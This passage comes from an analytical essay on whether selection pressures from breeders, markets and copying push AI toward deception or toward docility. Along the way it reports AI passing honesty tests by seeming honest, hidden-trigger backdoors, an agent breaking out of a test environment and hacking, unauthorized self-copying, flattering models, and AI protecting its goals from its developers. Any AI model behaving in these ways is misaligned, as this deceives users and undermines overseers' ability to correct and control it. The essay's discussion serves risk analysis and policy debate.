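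But breeding for one kind of good behaviour did not produce good behaviour in general. Trut reports that the tame pups snarled fiercely at one another when competing for their handler's attention. Animals bred to be calmer can also keep their old drives. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* cites an experiment in which researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people. The birds became calmer and more sociable but were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. On this account, domestication mostly changes how easily something triggers a behaviour and leaves the behaviour itself in place.

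### Weeds that look like crops

Farmers have also unintentionally bred weeds that they mistake for crops. For centuries, they have pulled barnyard grass out of rice paddies by hand. They can remove only the plants they recognise, so those that look most like rice are the most likely to survive and set seed. In parts of Asia, the weed has evolved upright seedlings that are very hard to tell from rice. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. Genetic evidence from the Yangtze basin suggests that the mimics there arose as recently as a thousand years ago.

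Suppose that weeders remove 90 per cent of ordinary barnyard grass but only 60 per cent of the plants that resemble rice. The mimics are then four times as likely to survive, so their ratio to the ordinary grass quadruples each season. If they start as one plant in a thousand, they will make up about half of the weeds after five seasons and nearly all of them after ten.

The farmers had foresight and a clear purpose, but they got the opposite of what they wanted. The grass did not need any intention to deceive them. This limits Boudry and Friederich's argument that a deceptive AI must already be selfish, because inspection can gradually produce a misleading appearance in something that has no selfish motives to hide.

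They could reply that barnyard grass was never domesticated, because farmers did not choose to reproduce it. False flax, a weed of flax fields, is harder to dismiss because farmers sowed it themselves, though unintentionally. Farmers cleaned their flax seed by winnowing, which separates seeds by how far moving air carries them. False flax evolved seeds that travel about as far as flax seeds, so winnowing did not remove them, and farmers sowed both the next year. Similarly, a developer that copies a model a million times also copies any faults that got through its tests.

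Sometimes the results are good. Vavilov argued that rye began as a weed among wheat and barley and came to resemble them so closely that people started growing it as a crop.

The easiest way for a fox to pass months of tameness tests was to be tame, but a weed could survive weeding by looking like rice without producing any. Some tests of AI resemble the fox test, because a model can hardly solve thousands of new arithmetic problems without being good at arithmetic. Tests of honesty may be more like weeding, since a model can pass either by being honest or by giving answers that examiners take for honest. If the second way is common, selection will favour it, which is the assumption behind Harris's result on deception.

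Still, the mimics had up to a thousand yearly generations to evolve, and the farmers could examine seedlings only by eye. AI developers can test the same model repeatedly and retrain it when they find a fault.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels responded to the domestication argument in a paper on evolvable AI, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as fit and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, according to their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They say that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism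 and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

Boudry points out that the distinction is nearly the same as the one between domesticated and feral populations. He replied with a letter to the journal titled *Domesticated, not feral*, which the three answered in July. Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and that breeding is safer, but they disagree about how safe breeding is and how long it will last.

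### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mainly object that breeders have selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste and maize size, which do not affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for intelligence, and people control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but that selection for intelligence will make AI more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

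Biological evidence supports the first half of that contrast. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication has changed animals' cognitive capacities only marginally. Breeders therefore have little experience of what happens when a domesticated species becomes much cleverer. The closest case may be the border collie, which shepherds bred partly for its ability to understand commands. Intelligence made collies easier to control, just as a language model that understands instructions better is easier to direct.

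Boudry responds that a desire to dominate does not come with cognitive ability. He gives the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control than before.

The chess example shows that an increase in ability doesn't always bring a desire for power. But it is a poor test of the objection, because skill at chess, like the taste of an animal's milk, has nothing to do with control. A program can become far better at chess without learning anything about its owners or computer security, whereas an agent selected for writing software, managing accounts and persuading customers acquires many of the skills it would need to get around the people who selected it.

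Boudry and Friederich use a chess program as an example of a system that lacks situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. They expect developers to build systems with this awareness because those systems will be more powerful. They therefore accept that future AI will differ from chess programs in a way that matters for control.

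Müller, Steels and Szathmáry need to explain why a capable system would use its skills against its owners' wishes. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that current systems have only narrow, programmed goals and would sit idle forever if nobody gave them a task. But people do give agents tasks, and a reader commenting on that essay cites an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An agent can do this because it helps with a task, without wanting to survive or dominate anyone. Control can therefore fail when a skilled agent has a badly limited goal, so the chess comparison is of little use for understanding agents.

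### Breeders who do not coordinate

Boudry and Friederich's account of breeding seems to fit a company that selects its own models better than it fits thousands of people altering open-weight ones. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who think the second situation "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", and replies that most domestication happened this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless choices by thousands of people with no central programme, and many of those people were not trying to change anything.

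His view has a historical precedent in what Darwin called unconscious selection. But unconscious selection is less reassuring than methodical selection. Each owner of pointers got the dogs he preferred, without anyone deciding what the breed would become. People who liked flat-faced dogs bred bulldogs and pugs that often struggle to breathe. Similarly, everyone who copies an AI model may have a sensible reason, yet the population of models may acquire a trait that none of those people wanted.

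The breeder's purposes also matter. A platform may want a model that holds people's attention or evades filters, and an attacker may want one that is good at attack, even if the original developer selected for docility. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the resulting traits selfish, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry finds this misleading. He compares a harmful AI of this sort to a cigarette designed to be addictive, and blames the people who wanted the profit.

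That is a fair account of who is responsible, but it doesn't make the outcome safer for the smoker. Breeding protects people from unwanted traits only if those who suffer from a trait can influence what gets copied. The owner of a guard dog can have it put down if it bites him, but may be content for it to bite strangers. Critics and regulators know whom to press for a correction when a single company is in charge, but if there are thousands of separate breeders, some will keep copying a trait that most people want to remove.

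### Judging by behaviour

Breeders mostly judge by what they can see, and judging AI this way can miss rare catastrophic failures. In the July reply, Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. Boudry agrees that people will probably have to judge AI by its surface features, but repeats that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without understanding genetics.

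Breeders' success depended on dogs behaving in much the same way whether or not they were being tested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to language models with hidden triggers, which behave normally until a particular input sets off different behaviour, and say that such triggers can persist through ordinary safety measures. A breeder who repeatedly tested a dog with such a trigger, but never set it off, would learn only how the dog behaved without it. Similarly, false flax passed the farmer's test every year because the test measured how the seed travelled through air, not which plant would grow from it.

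Boudry doubts that language models really deceive anyone, because he holds that a deployed model has no interests that a lie could serve. A model that produces lies in a story about a rogue AI is continuing the story, much as it would profess undying love in a romance. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Someone choosing which model to copy needs to know whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour afterwards. A model that lies only because the context resembles a story can still mislead people who rely on it.

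Unlike traditional breeders, developers can test identical copies of a model in thousands of situations and return to an older version if a later one loses a desirable trait. They have also begun to interpret some of what happens inside a network, progress that Boudry and Friederich mention in a footnote. If those methods improve enough, people will no longer have to judge AI by behaviour alone. Until then, breeding is a good way to remove visible faults but can't be relied on to remove hidden ones.

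### How near the danger is

In his letter, Boudry wrote that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" was overstated. They had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions", after the city where doctors first identified COVID-19. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history.

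Müller and colleagues answered that Boudry had misread the comparison. They meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. His original point also has a weakness, because a virus gets its abilities from evolution, but an AI can learn to break into computers during training. Its lack of a wild past is therefore little evidence of what it can do.

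Müller and colleagues cite AI systems that copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and an experiment in which systems copied themselves without being explicitly instructed to. They argue that because the collapse of society is a conceivable outcome, regulators should prepare for the worst that experts consider plausible.

Boudry distrusts this precautionary reasoning because it counts the risks of a technology but ignores the harm of doing without it. He blames such reasoning for opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He allows that an exception may be justified for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

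He also expects AI to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, but he doesn't expect catastrophe, because defenders have held off computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes one exception: prehistoric humans, a uniquely intelligent species, drove many large animals to extinction. He answers that docile AI would side with people against feral AI. That could work, but only if domestication succeeds well enough for people to trust the docile AI, and the other three disputes put that in doubt.

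The two sides agree more on policy than on forecasts. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Rana and Singh add that regulators can't enforce the line between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable limits. They suggest that developers of powerful agents keep records of each lineage, including its weights, instructions and memories. Under their proposal, no agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke.

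### When people stop being the breeders

At stage 1, AI is domesticated in the ordinary sense. People choose what to copy, for good or bad reasons, and the lessons from foxes and weeds both apply. The comparison still holds at stage 2, even though AI designs the variants. Harris expects people, at least initially, to decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Plant breeders who irradiate seeds don't design the variants either. But a breeder at stage 2 has more candidates to inspect and understands each one less, so unnoticed traits have more chances to get through.

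The domestication analogy stops applying at stage 3, well before any AI runs wild. Once AI systems decide which models receive chips and customers, they are the breeders, even if people wrote their instructions. People are then like cat owners, who provide food and shelter while the cats choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich would say that selection at this stage need not be blind, since the AI systems may have considerable foresight. But step 4 of their argument relied on people's preferences, and an AI breeder's foresight helps people only if the breeder shares those preferences.

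At stage 4, AI would be feral, though its domesticated past might still affect its behavior. Trut reports that several of the tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time but all eventually came back, probably because they could not have survived in the wild. Breeding for tameness had left them dependent on people. Developers, however, are selecting AI agents to work longer without help, which is closer to breeding a fox that can manage on its own.

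## Whether buyers and regulators select for traits that serve people

An AI product usually survives only if somebody pays for it and no authority bans it. Hendrycks expects competition for those customers to reward deception and ruthlessness. His critics expect the opposite:

1. Customers drop products that harm them, while regulators and courts punish companies whose products harm other people.
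2. Companies therefore gain by making AI helpful and safe.
3. So competition spreads traits that serve people, and selfish systems lose out.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects systems that serve people even slightly better than others to multiply and "take over the gene pool".

### Aircraft and reactors

Flying became far safer while airlines and manufacturers competed hard for customers. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Boudry and Friederich credit better engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers' strong preference for safe airlines. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly because a bad reputation can ruin them. After a bomb destroyed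 a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, serious failures in the airline's security came to light, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt it.

The calculated frequency of damage to reactor cores fell over the decades, although early critics of nuclear power had predicted that suppliers competing to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Our World in Data attributes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity to nuclear power, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and about 25 to coal. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who consider the safety rules excessive. The record on weapons is more mixed. Some governments used civilian nuclear aid to help build a bomb, while others accepted such aid as part of an agreement not to build one.

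Customers did much more to make air travel safer than to make nuclear reactors safer, because a nervous passenger can book another airline but a household can't tell which reactor supplied its electricity. Regulators and engineers made reactors safer, under pressure from a public that feared accidents.

Aviation is also an unusually favourable case for the objection, because a crash is immediate and visible, it kills customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. Markets do less for people who are not customers. A heavier car protects its occupants but endangers other people on the road. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe in *AI Survival Stories* that cars keep getting bigger even though road accidents kill over a million people a year.

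Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than either technology, partly because it has so many uses. Nuclear regulators can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, and require a defence against each. A general-purpose AI might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power in a few hands, seize resources itself, or do something nobody has thought of. Boudry and Friederich respond that a product with many uses also undergoes many kinds of testing, and that they see no reason why any of it should favour selfishness. But buyers mostly test a product for their own purposes, so a bank and a hospital may each examine a model carefully without checking whether it would help a terrorist.

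They also concede that AI is opaque, though they think breeders managed well enough without understanding genetics. Opacity is especially harmful in a market. Every airline can replace a faulty part once investigators trace a crash to it, but when a chatbot gives ruinous advice, its developer may not know what in the training caused it or whether rival models have the same fault. Customers then don't know which products to avoid.

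### What customers reward

Hendrycks's paper does not formally model customers' choices, as the economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen suggested starting from the fact that, at least early on, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant any more than a ruthless employee, though he said this depends on the job.

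Cowen also wanted the model to include principal-agent contracts, which economists use to study employers who can't observe everything a worker does. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the employer can take a fixed fee and let the worker keep the rest of what the project earns. The worker then bears the full cost of slacking, which is a strong reason to work hard. A risk-averse worker needs a steadier income, which protects against bad luck but also against part of the cost of slacking. Cowen expects a risk-averse AI to shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work, and people to stop investing in one that shirks altogether.

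Such a contract works only if the employer can measure the results and the worker values the pay. AI systems do not ordinarily own anything, so the nearest thing to pay is further use, which again depends on what pleases customers.

An AI can please customers now without benefiting them later. It can also benefit them while harming other people, or make itself hard to correct or switch off. Suppose a flattering model and a candid one start with equal use, and each one's use grows in proportion to how much it pleases people now. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

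| | Flattering model | Candid model | Average at start | Average after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases the buyer now | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Benefits the buyer later | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Benefits third parties | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Keeps people in control | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The flattering model's use grows by 20 per cent relative to its rival's in every round, and it ends with 86 per cent of all use. None of the customers wanted this outcome, but they get slightly more of what they reward and less of everything else.

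If customers gave equal weight to pleasure now and benefit later, the flattering model would score 10 and the candid one 11. The candid model would then account for 72 per cent of use after ten rounds. Third parties would be better off and people would have more control, even if no customer cared about either. So selection can improve a trait that nobody rewards, as long as it usually accompanies a trait that customers do reward.

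Customers have a less reliable incentive to choose AI that stays under human control than airline passengers have to choose safe flights, because passengers' own survival depends on safety. An agent that stops to ask permission is slower, and the customer who accepts the delay receives only a small part of the benefit.

### The evidence on flattery

Flattery is a good test of the objection because researchers have measured both how much customers like it and how it affects them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that the public can select for or against flattery. Users' ratings of individual answers helped make the model more flattering, and a public backlash helped end the update within days. People may judge flattery more harshly when they see it directed at someone else.

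Customers can also press a developer to keep a model it has replaced. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. The protesters were defending the ordinary GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, and some simply preferred it for their work. But users' attachment to a model can keep it in service whether or not it is good for them.

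Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects users' judgement. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either validated their behaviour or disapproved of it.

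After eight exchanges, people who had received validation felt 25 per cent more in the right than the others and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the model's answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted the model more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. As in the invented example, flattery pleased the customer but somewhat harmed a third party.

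These results don't separate a taste for flattery from a dislike of criticism, because the alternative was a disapproving model. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral option. They had 500 people talk to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of the participants did not choose the flattering AI, so a candid product could still find buyers.

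The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The harm was small, since they did not spend less time with other people or become measurably surer of their opinions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared relationship-seeking AI with relationship-avoiding AI. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but the effect faded over repeated sessions, and there was no lasting gain in wellbeing.

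Customers reward flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the answers became openly flattering. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit by giving one model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the version with no special instructions and 9 per cent for the most flattering version.

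Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy with one of these versions or a more mildly flattering one. Another 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on their emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate either flattering version above the ordinary model, and the final emails were about equally good. With only about 50 people per version, each experiment could have missed small differences.

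These results suggest that customers push flattery towards a moderate level and keep it there, which biologists call stabilising selection. The ordinary model in Naveed and Fain's tests already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark, so it may be near that level. If so, competition would discourage another update as flattering as the one in April 2025 but wouldn't make models more candid. The evidence is indirect because most of these experiments recorded ratings and intentions after short conversations, not what people pay for over several years.

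Better information may do little to change this. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a label can affect how people see a flattering chatbot without making them less susceptible to it. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that flattering advice influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

Boudry acknowledges that AI systems can be "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic", but he sees this as a sign of how hard companies, consumers and regulators press them to be obedient and helpful. He also quotes the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. This is good evidence that commercial success and safety can improve together, but weaker evidence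 about faults that the tests miss and customers enjoy.

### Buyers with other aims

Some customers want AI to do things to other people. An army may want it to be lethal, a fraudster may want convincing lies, and a political campaign may want it to be as persuasive as possible. These customers are satisfied when the product works on people who didn't choose it. Cappelen and colleagues see a milder conflict in ordinary business, because an AI worker has to promote its own company's success, often at another company's expense.

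Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that selection continues after release, even for a model that its developer has carefully made docile. Suppose a developer's tests reduce manipulative agents to 1 per cent of those built on its model, but platforms then copy the agents that hold attention best, which doubles the ratio of manipulative agents to honest ones each round. Manipulative agents will make up 24 per cent after five rounds and 91 per cent after ten. To make their share fall, someone would have to remove more than half of them in every round, which a single test before release can't do, however strict it is.

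### How far regulators can remove a model

Regulators can act for people who are not customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce serious risks, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No US federal agency has a comparable general power over AI models, though members of Congress have proposed creating one.

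A ban reduces a model's fitness in that market to almost nothing, however popular the model is. In the invented example, a rule banning models that score below 4 for their effect on third parties would remove the flatterer immediately. Companies would then compete only with models that met the standard. Aviation works roughly this way, since regulators decide which aircraft may fly and passengers choose among the airlines that fly them.

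The EU's regulatory power has gaps where the incentives are most worrying. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Regulators also need a way to recognise the harm. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce flattery, because both users' preferences and training methods reinforce it. They call flattery an unregulated category of harm and suggest that regulators require companies to audit models for it before release. Researchers can already measure flattery, so an audit for it is easier to design than one for a tendency to resist human control, which might appear only in rare circumstances.

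### A dispute over indifferent AI

Cappelen and colleagues' paper started an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* about where these incentives lead in the long run. They argue that humanity could survive extremely powerful AI that is indifferent rather than benevolent, such as AI that cares only about obscure mathematics or leaves Earth to explore space. But they think selection would work against such systems, so indifferent AI would not be a stable equilibrium. If an AI flew off into space without hurting anyone, its developers would go back to work on one they could exploit.

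In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc accepts that developers have reason to build AI that takes an interest in human affairs. He replies that this threatens humanity only if such AI would go on to destroy humanity, which the argument does not show. He adds that if developers have incentives to avoid indifferent AI, they should have much stronger incentives to build AI with no desire to destroy humanity, even as a means to something else.

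In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend three of their other arguments but do not discuss this one. One of those defences is still relevant to it. They suggest that AI systems might live under hostile conditions, in which people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models. A system that wanted to preserve itself would then have more reason to turn on people. But the market objection relies on this same constant replacement of inferior products to keep AI safe.

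Svarc is right that developers want safe products, since nobody can profit from a product that kills all its customers. But wanting a safe product does not ensure that selection will produce one. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, but nobody could learn from an AI disaster that destroyed humanity. Developers would have to rely on smaller failures that revealed the same fault in time. Cappelen and colleagues add that a good safety record may encourage researchers to build more powerful and possibly more dangerous systems.

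### When AI agents do the buying

A business can give an agent a budget and let it decide which models to call and which services to pay for. This would reduce some of the problems with human customers. An agent that chooses a translation model by price and error rate would not be swayed by flattery. It could also read every incident report before each purchase, which few people would do.

But an agent may consider only what its instructions mention. A human manager might refuse a cheap product after learning that it had hurt someone, while an agent told to minimise cost for a given quality might ignore the harm. Sellers would also adapt to these agents, for instance by tuning products to the scores agents consult or wording descriptions to sway them. Cowen's contracts would need another layer, because the business would have to give its purchasing agent a reason to choose well, and the agent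 would have to give the AI it hired a reason to perform well.

Mistakes could also spread faster. Human customers differ, so a product that fools some will usually fail to fool others. But if a million purchasing agents run on the same model, a seller that finds one weakness in it can win a million customers at once.

At stage 2, people can still review what agents buy and rewrite their instructions. At stage 3, human preferences affect selection only as far as the AI systems in charge take them into account. Regulators could still ban a product as long as some company was responsible for it. At stage 4, an AI that obtained its own computing power would need no customers, so losing access to a market would not stop it from spreading.

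## Whether exact copying keeps an AI's goals fixed

An AI that spread without customers or regulators would still be the same AI if every copy were identical to the first. Living things can't copy themselves so well, but a computer can copy a file a million times without changing a bit. Some writers on AI infer that evolution would then have little to work on:

1. Selection can keep changing a lineage only if new heritable differences keep appearing.
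2. Computers copy models exactly, and automatic checks catch the rare errors.
3. The copied file contains the AI's goals.
4. So the goals stay the same over any number of copies, and selection cannot make them more selfish.

The case for premise 2 is very strong. Premise 3 is doubtful for agents, which take many of their goals from instructions and memories. Premise 1 is true of long-run change but does not cover differences that already exist.

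### Nanodevices that cannot evolve

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument about a different technology. His *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) responds to Perry Metzger's prediction that selection will continue as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. To assess how strong that selection would be, Yudkowsky uses the Price equation without its transmission term, so the change in a trait equals its covariance with relative fitness. If individuals hardly differ in the trait, or in how fast they reproduce, the covariance is tiny even when the trait and reproduction rate are perfectly correlated.

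On this account, companies evolve poorly because they copy themselves badly. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per 100 million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage lasts through the 768 generations it needs to spread, and a second gene can then build on it.

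Nanodevices, molecule-sized machines that build more of themselves, might be designed so that they can't evolve. Yudkowsky takes up a suggestion from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, that designers encrypt each device's building instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles them all. A device with a mutation could then build nothing, so every working device would carry the same instructions.

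Yudkowsky allows that devices could pass on hardware faults even if their encrypted instructions stayed intact. A robot arm that lacked a carbon atom, for example, might build other arms that lacked the same atom. He calls such faults "prions" and imagines a beneficial one that lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. If the population doubled about every 1,000 seconds and 1 per cent of it started with the fault, the faster type would need some 21,000 years to make up half the population. But fewer than 300 doublings would use up every atom in the visible universe, so the devices would run out of material within four days. After that, evolution could continue only if many devices kept breaking down and freeing material for new ones.

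AI models don't lock up their material in this way, because an operator can delete one model and load another onto the same chips. Yudkowsky's argument also concerns complex adaptations, which need many rounds of selection. A reader replied in the comments that one round could be enough for a disaster. If a single device lost the circuit that makes it stop copying itself, its descendants could multiply without limit, even though no complex adaptation had evolved. Encryption might prevent such an accident, but it wouldn't stop someone from building a device without the circuit.

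### Goals stored like files

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. They argue that AGI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, that error correction could preserve those values for a very long time, and that keeping copies in different places would protect them from local accidents. They expect institutions built on AGI to be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disrupt them.

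Error correction works by storing extra data. Suppose a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year. If a computer keeps three copies and resets them all to the majority value every year, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, that falls to about once in 100 million. Each extra pair of copies costs little to store and makes failure hundreds of times less likely.

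The argument is simplest for an AI whose goals are stored in a separate file that the rest of the system reads but never changes. Language models have no such file. Training spreads whatever goals they have across the same weights that hold their knowledge of French and chemistry, so an AI that kept learning by changing its weights might change its goals too. Storing the original weights would preserve the old goals, but it would not make the newer version follow them.

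An agent may also have its own reason to prevent such changes. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) includes protecting its goals among the tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. As LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarizes the reasoning, an AI with altered goals would pursue different ends, which is undesirable by the standard of its present goals, so it will try to keep those goals unchanged. For example, an AI that wants to cure malaria would expect fewer cures if someone made it care about chess instead.

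This argument suggests that an AI's goals would be stable, but an AI that had acquired a bad goal would have the same reason to protect it from its developers. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), even a system with many replicas will usually want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of the replicas' commitment. Exact copying would reduce that doubt, though replicas in different situations could still come to act differently.

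### How accurate copying has to be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many errors a lineage can tolerate. Suppose that the best type in a population leaves σ times as many offspring as the others, and that each digit in its genetic sequence has a chance u of changing when copied. If the sequence has L digits, an offspring is perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL). The best type can maintain itself only if σ × e^(−uL) is greater than 1. The longest sequence that selection can maintain is therefore roughly

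L = ln σ / u

If the best type has twice as many offspring as its rivals and the error rate is 1 per cent, the limit on sequence length is about 69 digits. Beyond this error threshold, the best type loses perfect copies faster than it can replace them. An error rate of one in 100 million raises the limit to 69 million digits. Organisms reach such accuracy through proofreading and repair. Boudry and Friederich report that the initial copying of DNA gets about one base in 100,000 wrong, and that these processes reduce the rate at least a hundredfold.

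A model with 10¹² weights of 16 bits each makes a file of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. Error rates depend on the equipment and even on cosmic rays, but one wrong bit in 10¹⁵ is a reasonable assumption for illustration. The average copy would then contain 0.016 errors, so about one copy in 60 would have a mistake. At that rate, selection could maintain a file 43 times as long in a type with a twofold advantage, and an advantage of just 1.6 per cent would be enough to maintain this one.

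A computer can catch nearly all the remaining errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that almost always changes if any bit does. If the checksum has 256 bits, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of producing the right one. The computer discards any copy whose checksum is wrong and makes another.

Yudkowsky's encryption prevents a nanodevice with damaged instructions from building anything, whether or not anyone inspects it. But a model with a damaged weight may still run perfectly well, so a checksum helps only if some program calculates it and refuses to run the copies that fail. Checksums guard against accidental changes, but they don't stop an owner from changing the weights and recording a new checksum.

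### Variants that already exist

Exact copying stops random errors from building up within a lineage, but it doesn't stop selection among lineages that already differ. In the Price equation, exact copying sets the transmission term to zero and leaves the covariance term unchanged. Harris points out that without mutation, selection continues until only the fittest of the original types remains.

Suppose that 1 per cent of running models are of a type that people copy 10 per cent faster than the rest. The ratio of this type to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a tenth each generation, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. The same formula gives the number of generations for other cases:

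| Starting share | Copied 1% faster | Copied 10% faster | Copied 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 462 | 48 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 926 | 97 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,388 | 145 | 34 |

A type that starts ten thousand times rarer takes only three times as long to take over. In nature, bad luck eliminates most rare variants before they can spread. Yudkowsky cites the rule that a new mutation's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage, or 6 per cent for an advantage of 3 per cent. A model faces less of this risk if a company runs a million copies of it from the start.

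Accurate copying can help selection, since a favoured type spreads only if its offspring keep the advantage. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on uniformity as well as accuracy. The nanodevices in his example cannot evolve because they all start with the same instructions. AI models start out different, and the 1.86 million on Hugging Face include many variants for selection to act on. With exact copying, selection will eventually exhaust the existing differences if nobody makes new ones.

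Even if an AI model can be copied exactly, people regularly make new models. Boudry and Friederich ask whether mutations in AI will come mainly from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes, and complain that Hendrycks does not say. At present, nearly all come from designers. OpenAI could have kept every bit of GPT-4o intact when it retired the model from ChatGPT, and customers would still have received a different model with different behavior. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make an exception for intelligent action, which covers such changes, but intelligent action is routine in AI development.

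### The same weights in different circumstances

Agents with the same weights may act differently if their instructions, memories, tool results or records of past actions differ. Even if a checksum shows that two copies of a model are identical, one might search a bank's software for flaws so that the bank can repair them, while the other searches for flaws to exploit.

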